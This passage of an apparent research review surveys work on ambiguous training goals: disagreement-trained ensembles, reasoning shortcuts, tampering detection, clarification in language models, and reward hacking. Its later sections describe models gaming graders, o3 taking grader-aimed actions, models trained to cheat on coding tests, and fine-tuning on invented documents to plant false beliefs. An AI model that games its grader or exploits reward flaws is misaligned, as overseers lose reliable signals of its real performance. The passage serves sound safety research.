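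The comparison may be somewhat unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues tuned each penalty's strength at a dataset's default mix rate, typically close to 0.5, and they expect the best strength for D-BAT to depend on the mix rate. But Benoit and colleagues had tuned D-BAT separately at each rate and found the same decline. Several of these datasets also have two features of similar difficulty, and D-BAT's first network may mix them.

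Choosing ACE's settings required no target labels. For each candidate setting, the researchers added the loss on held-out source pictures to the disagreement loss on held-out target pictures. For ACE, this total predicted accuracy on the test data almost perfectly, whereas a lower source loss alone tended to accompany worse results. For DivDis, the source loss was almost unrelated to performance, although Lee and colleagues had found source accuracy a good predictor.

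### Estimating the bound

The same total loss can help choose the bound. In principle, it should stay roughly constant as the bound rises toward the true mix rate, then increase once ACE has to select pictures on which the correct heads agree. For example, if the true mix rate is 0.5 and the correct heads are 99% sure, raising the bound from 0.5 to 0.6 means that they agree on one in six of the selected pictures, and the disagreement loss on the selected pictures rises from 0.04 to about 1.6. The increase may be less abrupt in a real experiment because the heads can adapt to reduce that loss.

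Daniels and colleagues trained ACE with many bounds on four image datasets. The loss was a very strong indicator of the mix rate on the stacked pictures and a moderate one on Waterbirds and the celebrity faces. Picking the highest bound whose loss was in roughly the lowest fifth gave reasonable results. However, they chose that cutoff after seeing the true mix rates and test results, so it may not work on a new dataset. Training the model many times also takes more compute.

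When the bound is well above the true mix rate, heads may also satisfy it with a low loss by disagreeing over something irrelevant. A low loss therefore indicates only that some disagreement of the required size is easy to learn.

### When the source data contain exceptions

ACE does not need exceptions in the source data, but real datasets often have a few, so Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds dataset, which includes some.

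| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation for DivDis was 8.1 points). The difference is clearer in the background column, where ACE did 17.8 points better. Its second head had learned to identify the background quite accurately, even though both heads received bird labels, some of which contradicted the background.

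When the researchers gave the second head correct background labels for the source pictures, worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6% for ACE and 50.3% for D-BAT, but stayed at about 67% for DivDis. D-BAT probably improved because one of its networks now learned the background cleanly, which gave the other clearer predictions to disagree with.

These scores depend heavily on the setup; Lee and colleagues had reported 81.0% for DivDis. Methods that look for the exceptions can also do well. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) identifies them by applying a fixed disturbance to the inputs of a trained model and checking which predictions change. Predictions for the exceptions change more easily because a network tends to memorize them individually, while it classifies ordinary examples by a shared rule. Giving the identified examples more influence in training raised worst-group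 accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when true group labels were used. Kumar used a different setup, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that ACE has no clear advantage when the source data already contain the missing combinations.

### Remaining limits of ACE

Daniels and colleagues identify two fundamental limitations, the first being sensitivity to the bound. They suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs as another way to estimate the mix rate. But a photo of a cow on grass taken with a new camera is also unfamiliar, and the animal and background rules still give it the same label. A detector would have to flag only unfamiliar combinations of features.

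The second problem is that heads can disagree by using unrelated features while still fitting the source labels. Selecting only a few pictures reduces the pressure to do this, but ACE has no means of identifying irrelevant features, such as the direction an animal faces. The researchers suggest training the network to represent source and target pictures more similarly, which would make it harder for a head to respond differently to the two sets.

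The experiments were also limited to two heads and two clear concepts. The general formula covers more, but the number of possible disagreements grows quickly. F heads can give 2 to the power F combinations of answers, and all but two of these contain a disagreement. Four heads can therefore disagree in 14 ways and ten heads in 1,022, which is too many for a batch of 64 pictures to contain an example of each.

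No independent tests of ACE appear to have been published yet. Daniels and colleagues applied it to detecting tampered measurements, but its performance on other kinds of image and text, and with more concepts, is still largely unknown.

### Generating the missing pictures

If the target data contain no conflicting pictures, no choice of bound can help. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tried to generate conflicting pictures from the source data. They used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps.

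They trained these models on pictures in which several features always occurred together, such as coloured shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same class. The models still generated some new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in the training set. Early in training, the models produced many new combinations, but the pictures were poor. Later they produced fewer but more realistic ones, and after long training they mostly reproduced the original combinations. Getting new combinations that are also realistic therefore depends on stopping training at the right time.

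Scimeca and colleagues then trained ensembles of 100 networks to classify the original pictures and disagree on 3,000 generated ones. For comparison, they trained other ensembles to disagree on real pictures with the missing combinations. They tried five measures of disagreement, including the mutual information that DivDis uses. The table gives the number of networks that relied mainly on something other than the easiest feature, under whichever measure produced the most.

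| Pictures used for disagreement | Shapes, not using colour | Faces, not using ethnicity | Faces, not using pale skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Generated | 11 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Real | 16 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

Generated pictures gave a good part of the benefit of real ones without the need to collect new data. But in every case most networks still used the shortcut, so the results don't support the paper's broader conclusion that the method is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts. A few good networks among 100 might be enough for a method that later chooses one hypothesis, but it isn't clear that the ones that avoided the shortcut were good. In the experiment where nine networks stopped relying on pale skin, the ensemble's average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 85.7% to 65.0%. Some networks may have abandoned the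 shortcut without properly learning another rule.

A generator trained on a much wider collection of pictures might supply better examples, because its training data include many of the combinations that a small dataset lacks. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues adapted such a generator to balance face datasets in which blond hair appears mostly on women. This balancing requires someone to know which combination is rare, whereas Scimeca and colleagues' models produced new combinations without anyone specifying which features to separate.

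*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein and Scimeca, 2024) uses no extra pictures. Its method finds training examples that are difficult for the models and encourages an ensemble to disagree on them. It improved results on ImageNet, a much larger dataset than those in most earlier tests of disagreement training. The difficult examples may include exceptions to a shortcut, such as an animal on an unusual background. When the shortcut is completely correlated with the label, however, the training data contain no exceptions, so even the most difficult picture of a cow shows it on grass.

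## Choosing the intended hypothesis, 2022 to 2026

Even if training has produced a list of good hypotheses that includes the intended one, someone still has to pick it out. If the hypotheses can differ in n independent yes/no ways, there can be up to 2ⁿ of them, or 1,024 when n is ten. Ten labels are then enough to find the intended hypothesis if each halves the list. A label with r possible values can at best divide the length of the list by r.

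A label helps only if it rules out at least one candidate hypothesis. When two hypotheses conflict on a share m of the target data (the mix rate), a randomly chosen label separates them with probability m, so finding a useful label takes 1/m labels on average. At a mix rate of 0.1, that is ten labels, and about 12% of the time even 20 random labels would fail to separate the hypotheses. Active querying, as in DivDis, takes one label at any mix rate above zero.

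Learned hypotheses also match their intended rules imperfectly. Suppose the head that has learned the intended rule is right 90% of the time when two heads disagree about a picture. Choosing between the heads with a single label then gives the wrong head 10% of the time, and using the majority of three labels reduces this to 2.8%.

### Right actions from wrong concepts

The most detailed work on counting candidate hypotheses concerns neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognizes concepts in an input and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into an answer. Designers usually label only the answers. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop at the right times.

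This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model reaches the right answer through wrongly learned concepts. The labels specify what the car should do but not what its concepts mean. The mistake does no harm until another rule uses the same concepts. In the survey's example, another rule lets the car drive on in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. The network misclassifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the car drives on.

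Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts. They treat each candidate as a map from the true combination of concepts to the combination the network outputs. A map fits if the logical rules still give the right answer for every combination in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of maps that fit, minus one for the intended map.

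For example, suppose a picture shows two digits, each 0 or 1, and is labeled by whether they differ. There are four possible pairs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps from the true pair to the pair the network reports. Because 00 and 11 have the same label, the network can report each as either 00 or 11, which gives 2² possibilities. The same holds for 01 and 10. In total, 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the training data lacked 11, the network could report it as any of the four pairs, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 maps would fit.

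The network's design can rule out many of these maps. If the network must read each digit separately and by the same rule, only the intended map and one that swaps 0 and 1 fit the full training data.

In general, M combinations that share an answer multiply the number of maps by M to the power M. The car has three yes/no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), and only one of their eight combinations allows it to drive. The other seven all mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps produce perfect driving, and all but one of them misreport at least one concept. This count applies when the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any map.

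The direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. But a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong, so a full guarantee may require labels for every combination, and 21 yes/no concepts have about 2.1 million. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reduces the labelling needed by giving the network a few labelled examples of each concept and making it classify new inputs by their similarity to these. If the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, one example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling everything. Concepts in real pictures may not separate this clearly. According to Marconato and colleagues, neither full concept labels nor this method prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a dataset of pictures from car dashboards.

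### An ensemble that is uncertain about the ambiguous concepts

Annotators could save effort if they knew which concepts were in doubt. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, try to show them. BEARS trains several networks one after another, each to give the right answers while reporting different concepts from the rest. For the t-th network, training maximizes

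(log-probability of the correct answers) + γ₁ · KL(pₜ ‖ average of p₁ to pₜ) + γ₂ · H(pₜ).

Here pₜ is the network's probabilities for the possible concepts. KL measures how far they are from the ensemble's average, H measures how spread out they are, and γ₁ and γ₂ weight the two terms. The finished system averages the concept probabilities of all its networks.

Suppose one network classifies both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another classifies both as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions for a picture of a pedestrian gives each concept a probability of 50%. Both networks recognize green lights correctly, so the averaged prediction for a green light is still confident. The car still stops for the pedestrian, because it must stop for both pedestrians and red lights.

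DivDis and D-BAT need target data in which the candidate rules conflict, but BEARS can work with the training pictures alone. Those pictures have no concept labels, so the networks can predict different concepts while giving the same answer for every picture.

The ensemble also represents a kind of uncertainty that many single networks cannot. In the two-digit example, a picture of a 1 and a 0 should be read as "1, 0" or "0, 1" with equal probability. A network that predicts each digit independently would have to give each value a probability of 50%, and would then give "1, 1" a probability of 25%, even though that pair implies the wrong answer.

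Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS on MNIST-Half, where a system learns to add two handwritten digits between 0 and 4 from a few kinds of sum. DeepProbLog, a standard neuro-symbolic system, got at least 90% of the familiar sums right but only about 43% of the digits. The table gives the calibration error for concepts, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Familiar sums | New sums | Dashboard pictures |
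|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| With BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

DeepProbLog's confidence in its answers to the familiar sums was almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0.02, so a user could not have detected the misread digits from it. BEARS improved the calibration of concepts more than an ordinary ensemble did, for the same reason that disagreement training finds more rules than new random seeds do. The error on real driving pictures was still large, at 0.58, and a user who relied on the system's confidence there would accept many wrong concepts.

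The improved uncertainty estimates from BEARS helped to choose which objects to label. In a puzzle dataset called Kandinsky, the system has to judge whether a picture of coloured shapes follows the same rule as two others. Marconato and colleagues started with ten labelled red squares and then requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Without it, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects, because the system was confident about concepts it had learned wrongly.

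A newer method, NeSyDM, replaces the ensemble with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step. According to the survey, NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Bounds on the number of labels

How many labels a system needs depends on how the remaining candidates differ. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse this for systems that read each kind of picture in one fixed way. In their version of MNIST-Half, the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums settle the digits 0 and 1. The other two allow three readings:

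| Picture of | Intended reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

One label for a picture of a 2, a 3 or a 4 identifies the right reading, while a label for a 0 or a 1 is wasted. General knowledge can replace the label here. Both shortcuts use some digit twice, so requiring each digit to appear exactly once among the readings eliminates them. (BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0, which its developers describe as the only one the data settle. If the network reads every picture by the same rule, 1 is settled too, and some of that uncertainty is unnecessary.)

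Takemura and colleagues prove general bounds on the number of labels needed to identify the intended reading when readings use each concept once. Suppose there are k shortcuts, r concepts, and d kinds of picture whose reading is in dispute. Any method needs at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, and d labels are always enough, one for each disputed kind of picture.

Their main example has four kinds of picture, A to D, which stand for the digits 0 to 3. The system is given only two constraints, A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight assignments of digits fit, because A can be any of the four digits, which fixes D, and B can then be either of the two left over. The lower bound on the number of labels needed to identify the intended assignment is log₄ 8 = 1.5, which rounds up to two, and the upper bound is four. Two labels are enough, because learning that A is 0 leaves two assignments and then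 learning that B is 1 leaves one.

One simple strategy is to ask about the kind of picture with the largest number of different candidate readings. This provably never needs more labels than the smaller of k and d.

They give only rough estimates for two other strategies. Greedy querying, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidates, typically takes on the order of k · log₂ k labels or fewer. Random querying takes about that number multiplied by the total number of kinds of picture and divided by d. Neither estimate has a worst-case guarantee, and both can be far too high. With the seven shortcuts of the four-digit example, both estimates come to about 20 labels, but one label from each pair is enough to identify the intended hypothesis, so random querying needs only three on average.

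These results assume a complete list of candidates and answers without errors. Completing the list is hard in principle because deciding whether any shortcut remains is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. In practice, a logic solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped at 10,000 shortcuts on the larger ones.

Takemura and colleagues then removed shortcuts by fixing one reading at a time, which has the same effect as adding a concept label. One or two fixes were enough for each digit task. A reduced version of Kandinsky needed eight and the driving dataset BDD-OIA needed 21, which is every concept in those tasks, so the procedure saved no labelling. However, they replaced the training data with a few handwritten examples (two for Kandinsky and eight for BDD-OIA), and the full data might leave less ambiguity.

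### When nobody can supply the label

All these methods rely on a person who can recognize the right answer. But sometimes the person sees only sensor readings. For example, a camera may show a diamond still in its vault because a thief has placed a photograph in front of the lens. Measurement tampering detection is the task of distinguishing real successes from faked ones in such cases.

A 2023 benchmark by Roger and colleagues has two kinds of data. In the trusted data, the measurements are always accurate. In the untrusted data, which also contain harder cases, an agent may tamper with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. Because the outcome in the trusted data is good exactly when the measurements indicate that it is, a model trained on these data can learn either "the outcome is good" or "the measurements indicate a good outcome".

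Daniels and colleagues applied ACE, which trains two heads to disagree confidently on the target cases where they already differ most. They had no labels for the real outcomes in the untrusted data, but they knew that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. The outcome and the measurements can therefore conflict only when the outcome is bad and the measurements are good.

The loss builds this in by omitting the opposite kind of disagreement. On every selected case, training pushes the first head toward "bad" and the second toward "good", so the first head becomes the detector of real outcomes and nobody has to choose between the heads afterwards. Disagreement in only one direction is correct here because a real success always comes with good measurements, but good measurements can occur without a real success. When cows and grass were the competing features, it was instead a sign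 that the heads had learned the AND and OR rules.

The tests used two of the benchmark's datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories. The models were CodeGen-350M for the first and Pythia-1B for the second, small language models with about 350 million and one billion weights. Daniels and colleagues compared ACE and DivDis with three other methods:

- The first trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representation, to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in the trusted data.
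- The second predicts whether all the measurements will be positive, using a model trained on both kinds of data.
- The third probes for evidence of tampering. It learns to distinguish untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict one another from trusted cases.

The score is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a real success above a fake one, averaged over eight random seeds. Guessing scores 0.5. Probing for evidence of tampering did best, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories it scored lower than the probe but much higher than the two simpler methods. DivDis also beat the simpler methods on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories. The probe's scores were higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 reported with the original benchmark, but Daniels and colleagues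 warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

Even a detector that reaches 0.961 raises many false alarms if fakes are rare. If its scores for real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, it could catch about 89% of the fakes while flagging 11% of the real successes. If one in ten reported successes were fake, about half of its alarms would be false.

The winning probe depends on incomplete tampering, because it learns from attempts that changed some measurements and missed others. ACE doesn't use the measurements in the untrusted data. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that it could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to miss a measurement when tampering, but their experiment did not include such an agent.

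The conditions also suited ACE, because its assumed lower bound on the mix rate was 0.1 and about 10% of the untrusted cases were faked successes. Other tasks may offer no fact as convenient as the one about when tampering occurs. For example, no comparable fact indicates whether a picture of a cow on sand belongs with the cows or the camels. One condition was less favourable to ACE. The untrusted cases are harder overall, so the heads could disagree about a case just because it is difficult.

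### Wrong lists and wrong answers

A few labels can identify the best candidate on a list without showing that every candidate is wrong. The chosen candidate needs a separate check, which takes more labels than choosing it did. Catching a rule that is wrong on 10% of the target data with 95% probability requires labeling 29 random examples, and catching one that is wrong on 1% requires 299. These examples must come from all the target data, because labeling only those on which the candidates disagree cannot uncover a mistake they all share.

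Agreement among the candidates is also weak evidence that a concept is unambiguous. In theory, BEARS may need one network for every map that fits the answers, and the simple driving example has 823,543 such maps. Marconato and colleagues found that five to ten networks were enough to improve calibration considerably, but so few networks could easily agree on a concept that is ambiguous.

The person may also answer a question that doesn't help to identify the intended hypothesis. If they look at a picture of a pedestrian and confirm that the car was right to stop, their answer doesn't rule out any shortcut, because every shortcut also predicts stopping. They need to be asked whether the picture shows a pedestrian or a red light.

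Occasional mistakes also add up. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a series of ten questions has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. Taking the majority of three people's answers reduces this to about 7% if their mistakes are independent, but it doesn't help if the wording misleads all three in the same way. Using large pretrained models as annotators is cheaper, but Marconato and colleagues warn that they can add a lot of noise because they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

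### One hypothesis or several

After training, a system can keep one hypothesis, or it can keep them all and abstain where they differ. Daniels and colleagues mention both uses for ACE. The emergency rule for the car shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that the ensemble again consists of one network that reports pedestrians and red lights alike as red lights and another that reports both as pedestrians. Both drive perfectly under the ordinary rule. In an emergency, when only a pedestrian should stop the car, they differ:

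| On the road in an emergency | Network that reports red lights | Network that reports pedestrians | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | go | stop | stop |

Choosing between the two networks cannot succeed because neither is the intended hypothesis. A label for a pedestrian eliminates the first network, leaving the second, which makes the car wait at every red light. A label for a red light then eliminates the second network too. Keeping both works better because they disagree in exactly the two cases where the concepts are unreliable, so the car can stop or ask for help. An ensemble's warning can therefore be useful even when none of its members is right, a case that KWIK's guarantee of correct answers does not cover.

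However, the warning does not supply the missing concept. Each network gives the same output for pedestrians as for red lights, so combining their outputs cannot separate the two. Someone has to label the concepts and train the networks further. The problem would be easier to fix if a network had only swapped the two names. The survey points out that people can correct a consistent swap by renaming the concepts, but renaming cannot separate concepts that a network has merged.

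A system that abstains whenever its hypotheses disagree will ask for help more often as the list grows. If five rival rules each conflict with the intended one on an independent, random 10% of inputs, the system will interrupt people on 41% of inputs. Choosing one hypothesis takes only a few labels at the start, and the system can then answer every input. Where one action is clearly safer, a system can sometimes take it without asking, as the car does when it stops, but an ambulance that stopped at every red light would be too slow in an emergency.

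A compromise is to delete only the hypotheses an answer refutes, as a KWIK learner does. With two heads, the first useful answer leaves one hypothesis, so the designers would have to train new alternatives as the unlabelled data change, adding the earlier answers to the labelled set. Each round of training takes more computing, and the new alternatives come too late for cases the system has already decided.

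## Ambiguous goals in language models, 2022 to 2026

A large language model can state competing rules in words. Given the labelled tank photographs, a model that accepts images could write that the labels might refer to tanks or to overcast skies, and ask which the sender meant. Yudkowsky wanted learners to raise this question, and Christiano expected that a capable reasoner would easily think of it and would need only a motive to ask.

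Pointing out ambiguity in someone else's request is a different ability from recognizing that one's own training left one's goals ambiguous. The model's input includes the request but not its training history. A model that learned the wrong goal may have no more evidence of the mistake than the CoinRun agent had. Both kinds of ambiguity are harder to test for in language models than in classifiers, because a language model can receive almost any text and no fixed pool of target data covers every case where two interpretations conflict.

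### Requests with more than one reading

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin et al., 2022) introduces AmbiBench, an early test that compares people and language models on tasks with ambiguous instructions or examples. Suppose a prompt labels "The heron stood in the marsh" as X and "The clerk sat in the office" as Y. The labels could separate animals from people or outdoors from indoors, and a labeled example of a heron in an office would show which. If the two features always occur together, even the 20 examples in a full AmbiBench episode leave the question open.

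AmbiBench covers only ambiguity between two tasks, though Tamkin and colleagues note that a real prompt may fit any number of them. The benchmark tests whether a model identifies the intended task, but not whether it asks which one is meant.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether ten models recognize ambiguous questions and, separately, whether they ask for clarification. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions that people have marked as clear or ambiguous. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test, the model judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, it received only the question, and a second model classified the reply as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

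When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions without that instruction, they typically answered more than 95% of the time and almost never refused. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The recognition scores overstate how well the models detect ambiguity, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. At least four of the ten did so for most of the clear questions. If a model flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones, about 61% of its flags would be correct, compared with 57.5% for random flagging. If such a model asked whenever it suspected ambiguity, it would interrupt people constantly and often unnecessarily. The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is real,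 but closing it would also require better recognition.

The scoring may also make the models look worse than they are. A reply that gives one answer for each film about Annie would probably count as a plain answer, although it shows the user the ambiguity and saves a round of questions.

Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages related to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. A passage about the 1982 film can help a model name an actress, but not tell which film the user means. The models seem to have treated an answer in the passages as a sign that the question was clear.

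When models did recognize an ambiguity, they often explained it differently from people. They were more likely to point to several people or things with the same name, and less likely to point to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a battlefield. A model can be right that something is missing and still ask about the wrong thing, which is similar to Soares's worry about a system that asks about breezes before brains.

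Su and Cardie attribute the lack of questions to training, which rewards replies that human raters find helpful. This is plausible, but their experiment did not vary the training and so did not test it. They tested Claude 3.5, Qwen2.5 and OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1. All are several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

### When guessing is reasonable

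People also often guess what ambiguous instructions mean. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which an "architect" gives building instructions to a "builder". The human builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. They usually acted on an assumption and let the architect correct them, but some ambiguities persisted and caused confusion later. In one such conversation, a language model asked directly which of two objects "the previous one" meant.

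A question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the inconvenience of asking. A user who gets an answer about the wrong actress loses a few seconds and can rephrase the question, so guessing is often better. But if an agent is 98% sure which folder to delete and a mistake would destroy five hours of work, the expected loss from guessing is 2% of 300 minutes, or six minutes, while asking takes a few seconds. A low rate of clarifying questions on trivia is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will ask when a mistake would be serious. MIRI's standard of no significant mistakes concerns cases like the folder.

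### Reward models that agree until a policy exploits them

Developers face the ambiguity of goals when they train the model itself. People can't rate every reply, so developers commonly train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. It gives each reply a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b is

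1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

A lead of two points gives a probability of about 88%. The developers then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to write replies with high scores.

The comparisons used to train a reward model may fit several scoring rules. If the more accurate reply in each pair is also the longer one, a reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores length can make the same predictions. Their predictions start to differ when a policy learns to write long, empty replies. The policy produces this off-distribution data itself, because training pushes it toward replies that the reward model overrates. Exploiting a reward model's errors this way is called reward hacking.

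Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models which agree in-distribution can disagree on the replies a policy learns to produce. Beyond some point, training a policy against one reward model no longer raised its score from another trained on the same preference comparisons. The goal was underspecified because the comparisons did not determine which score the policy should maximize.

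They also combined several reward models into ensembles, which they used to train policies and to choose the best of several finished replies. Ensembles outperformed single reward models. They generalized better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when their members differed only in the fine-tuning seed. This is consistent with Yang and Park's city experiment, which later found that pretraining seeds had a large effect. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member of the ensemble made similar errors.

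For example, three reward models could score three replies, and the system could combine each reply's scores by taking either the average or the lowest.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trick that fools one model | 12 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Trick that fools all three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both reject the second reply, which exploits a flaw in only one model. If that model gave the reply 18 points instead of 12, its average would rise to 7 and it would win under averaging, but its lowest score would still be 1. Neither method can reject the third reply, which exploits a flaw in all three models. A system that asked a person whenever the models' scores disagreed would ask about the second reply and approve the third without asking.

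Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose that each model's score for a reply is the true value plus a shared error of 2 points and an individual error with a standard deviation of 3. If the individual errors are independent, averaging nine models reduces their standard deviation to 1 and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.3, but the shared error stays at 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. A growing ensemble guarantees protection against reward hacking if its reward models are unbiased. If they share a bias, the policy still converges, but to the one that best fits the biased average.

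Later work has also reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which several output heads share one network, as in DivDis, and others that give each member its own small set of added weights. The added weights were more effective against reward hacking than separate heads. The review also cites work that stresses diversity among the reward signals. Sharing a network saves computation, but the members then have more of their internal representation in common, which gives them more chances to make the same mistake.

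Disagreement training could address the shared errors directly, and the new replies that a policy constantly produces during training could serve as the unlabelled data that DivDis and ACE need. Developers could train two reward heads to fit the human comparisons while scoring the policy's replies differently, then ask people to compare the replies on which the heads differ most. The mix rate would change during training, because a policy that learns to exploit the length rule writes more and more replies in which length and accuracy conflict. Developers would therefore need to retrain the heads repeatedly and adjust the bound on disagreement as the policy changes.

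### Two motives with the same training record

Reward models are separate networks whose scores developers can compare. It is harder to tell what the policy itself has learned to pursue. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, working at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They contrast a model that does what its developers intend with a "reward-seeker", which does what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

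If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both motives lead to the same outputs and earn the same reward on every training task. In CoinRun, developers could distinguish between the possible goals by moving the coin and continuing to reward the agent for reaching it. Adding new tasks doesn't distinguish between the motives here, because the grader scores those tasks too, and a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly does well on all of them.

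If the grader rewards the wrong behaviour on 3% of tasks, a well-informed reward-seeker outscores a model with the intended motive on those tasks, which turns underspecification into structural conflict. Adding tasks can leave the motives tied or favour the reward-seeker, but it can favour the intended motive only where the reward-seeker misjudges the grader or wastes effort predicting it.

The difference appears when grading is flawed or absent. A reward-seeker may prefer work that looks correct to work that is correct, and it has no clear goal when nobody is grading. It can also score well on honesty tests, because those are graded too. Training it on its failures may only teach it more about what graders reward in those settings.

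Asking a model about its motive is an unreliable test. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30–32% of cases, but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stating a conflict in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. One model gave the intended answer, siding with users, but its reasoning was that graders would reward this, which was the motive the researchers were trying to detect.

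### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages that all treat the same false claim as true. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a feature with two opposite forms, such as single or double quotation marks in program code.
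2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards single quotes and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants double quotes.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning either preference, and compare how often they use single quotes.

The difference between the two rates is the grader gap. If the first copy uses single quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. When averaging, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a feature that already appears 95% of the time has little room to rise.

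The documents need to describe two authorities with opposing preferences. In preliminary experiments they described only one authority's preference, and models often inferred that others shared it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's style might be trying to serve users who it assumes agree with the grader. Stating that the users want the opposite of what the grader wants removes this explanation.

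To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the authority it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

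A further check used models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average grader gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less strongly.

### What the later versions of o3 did
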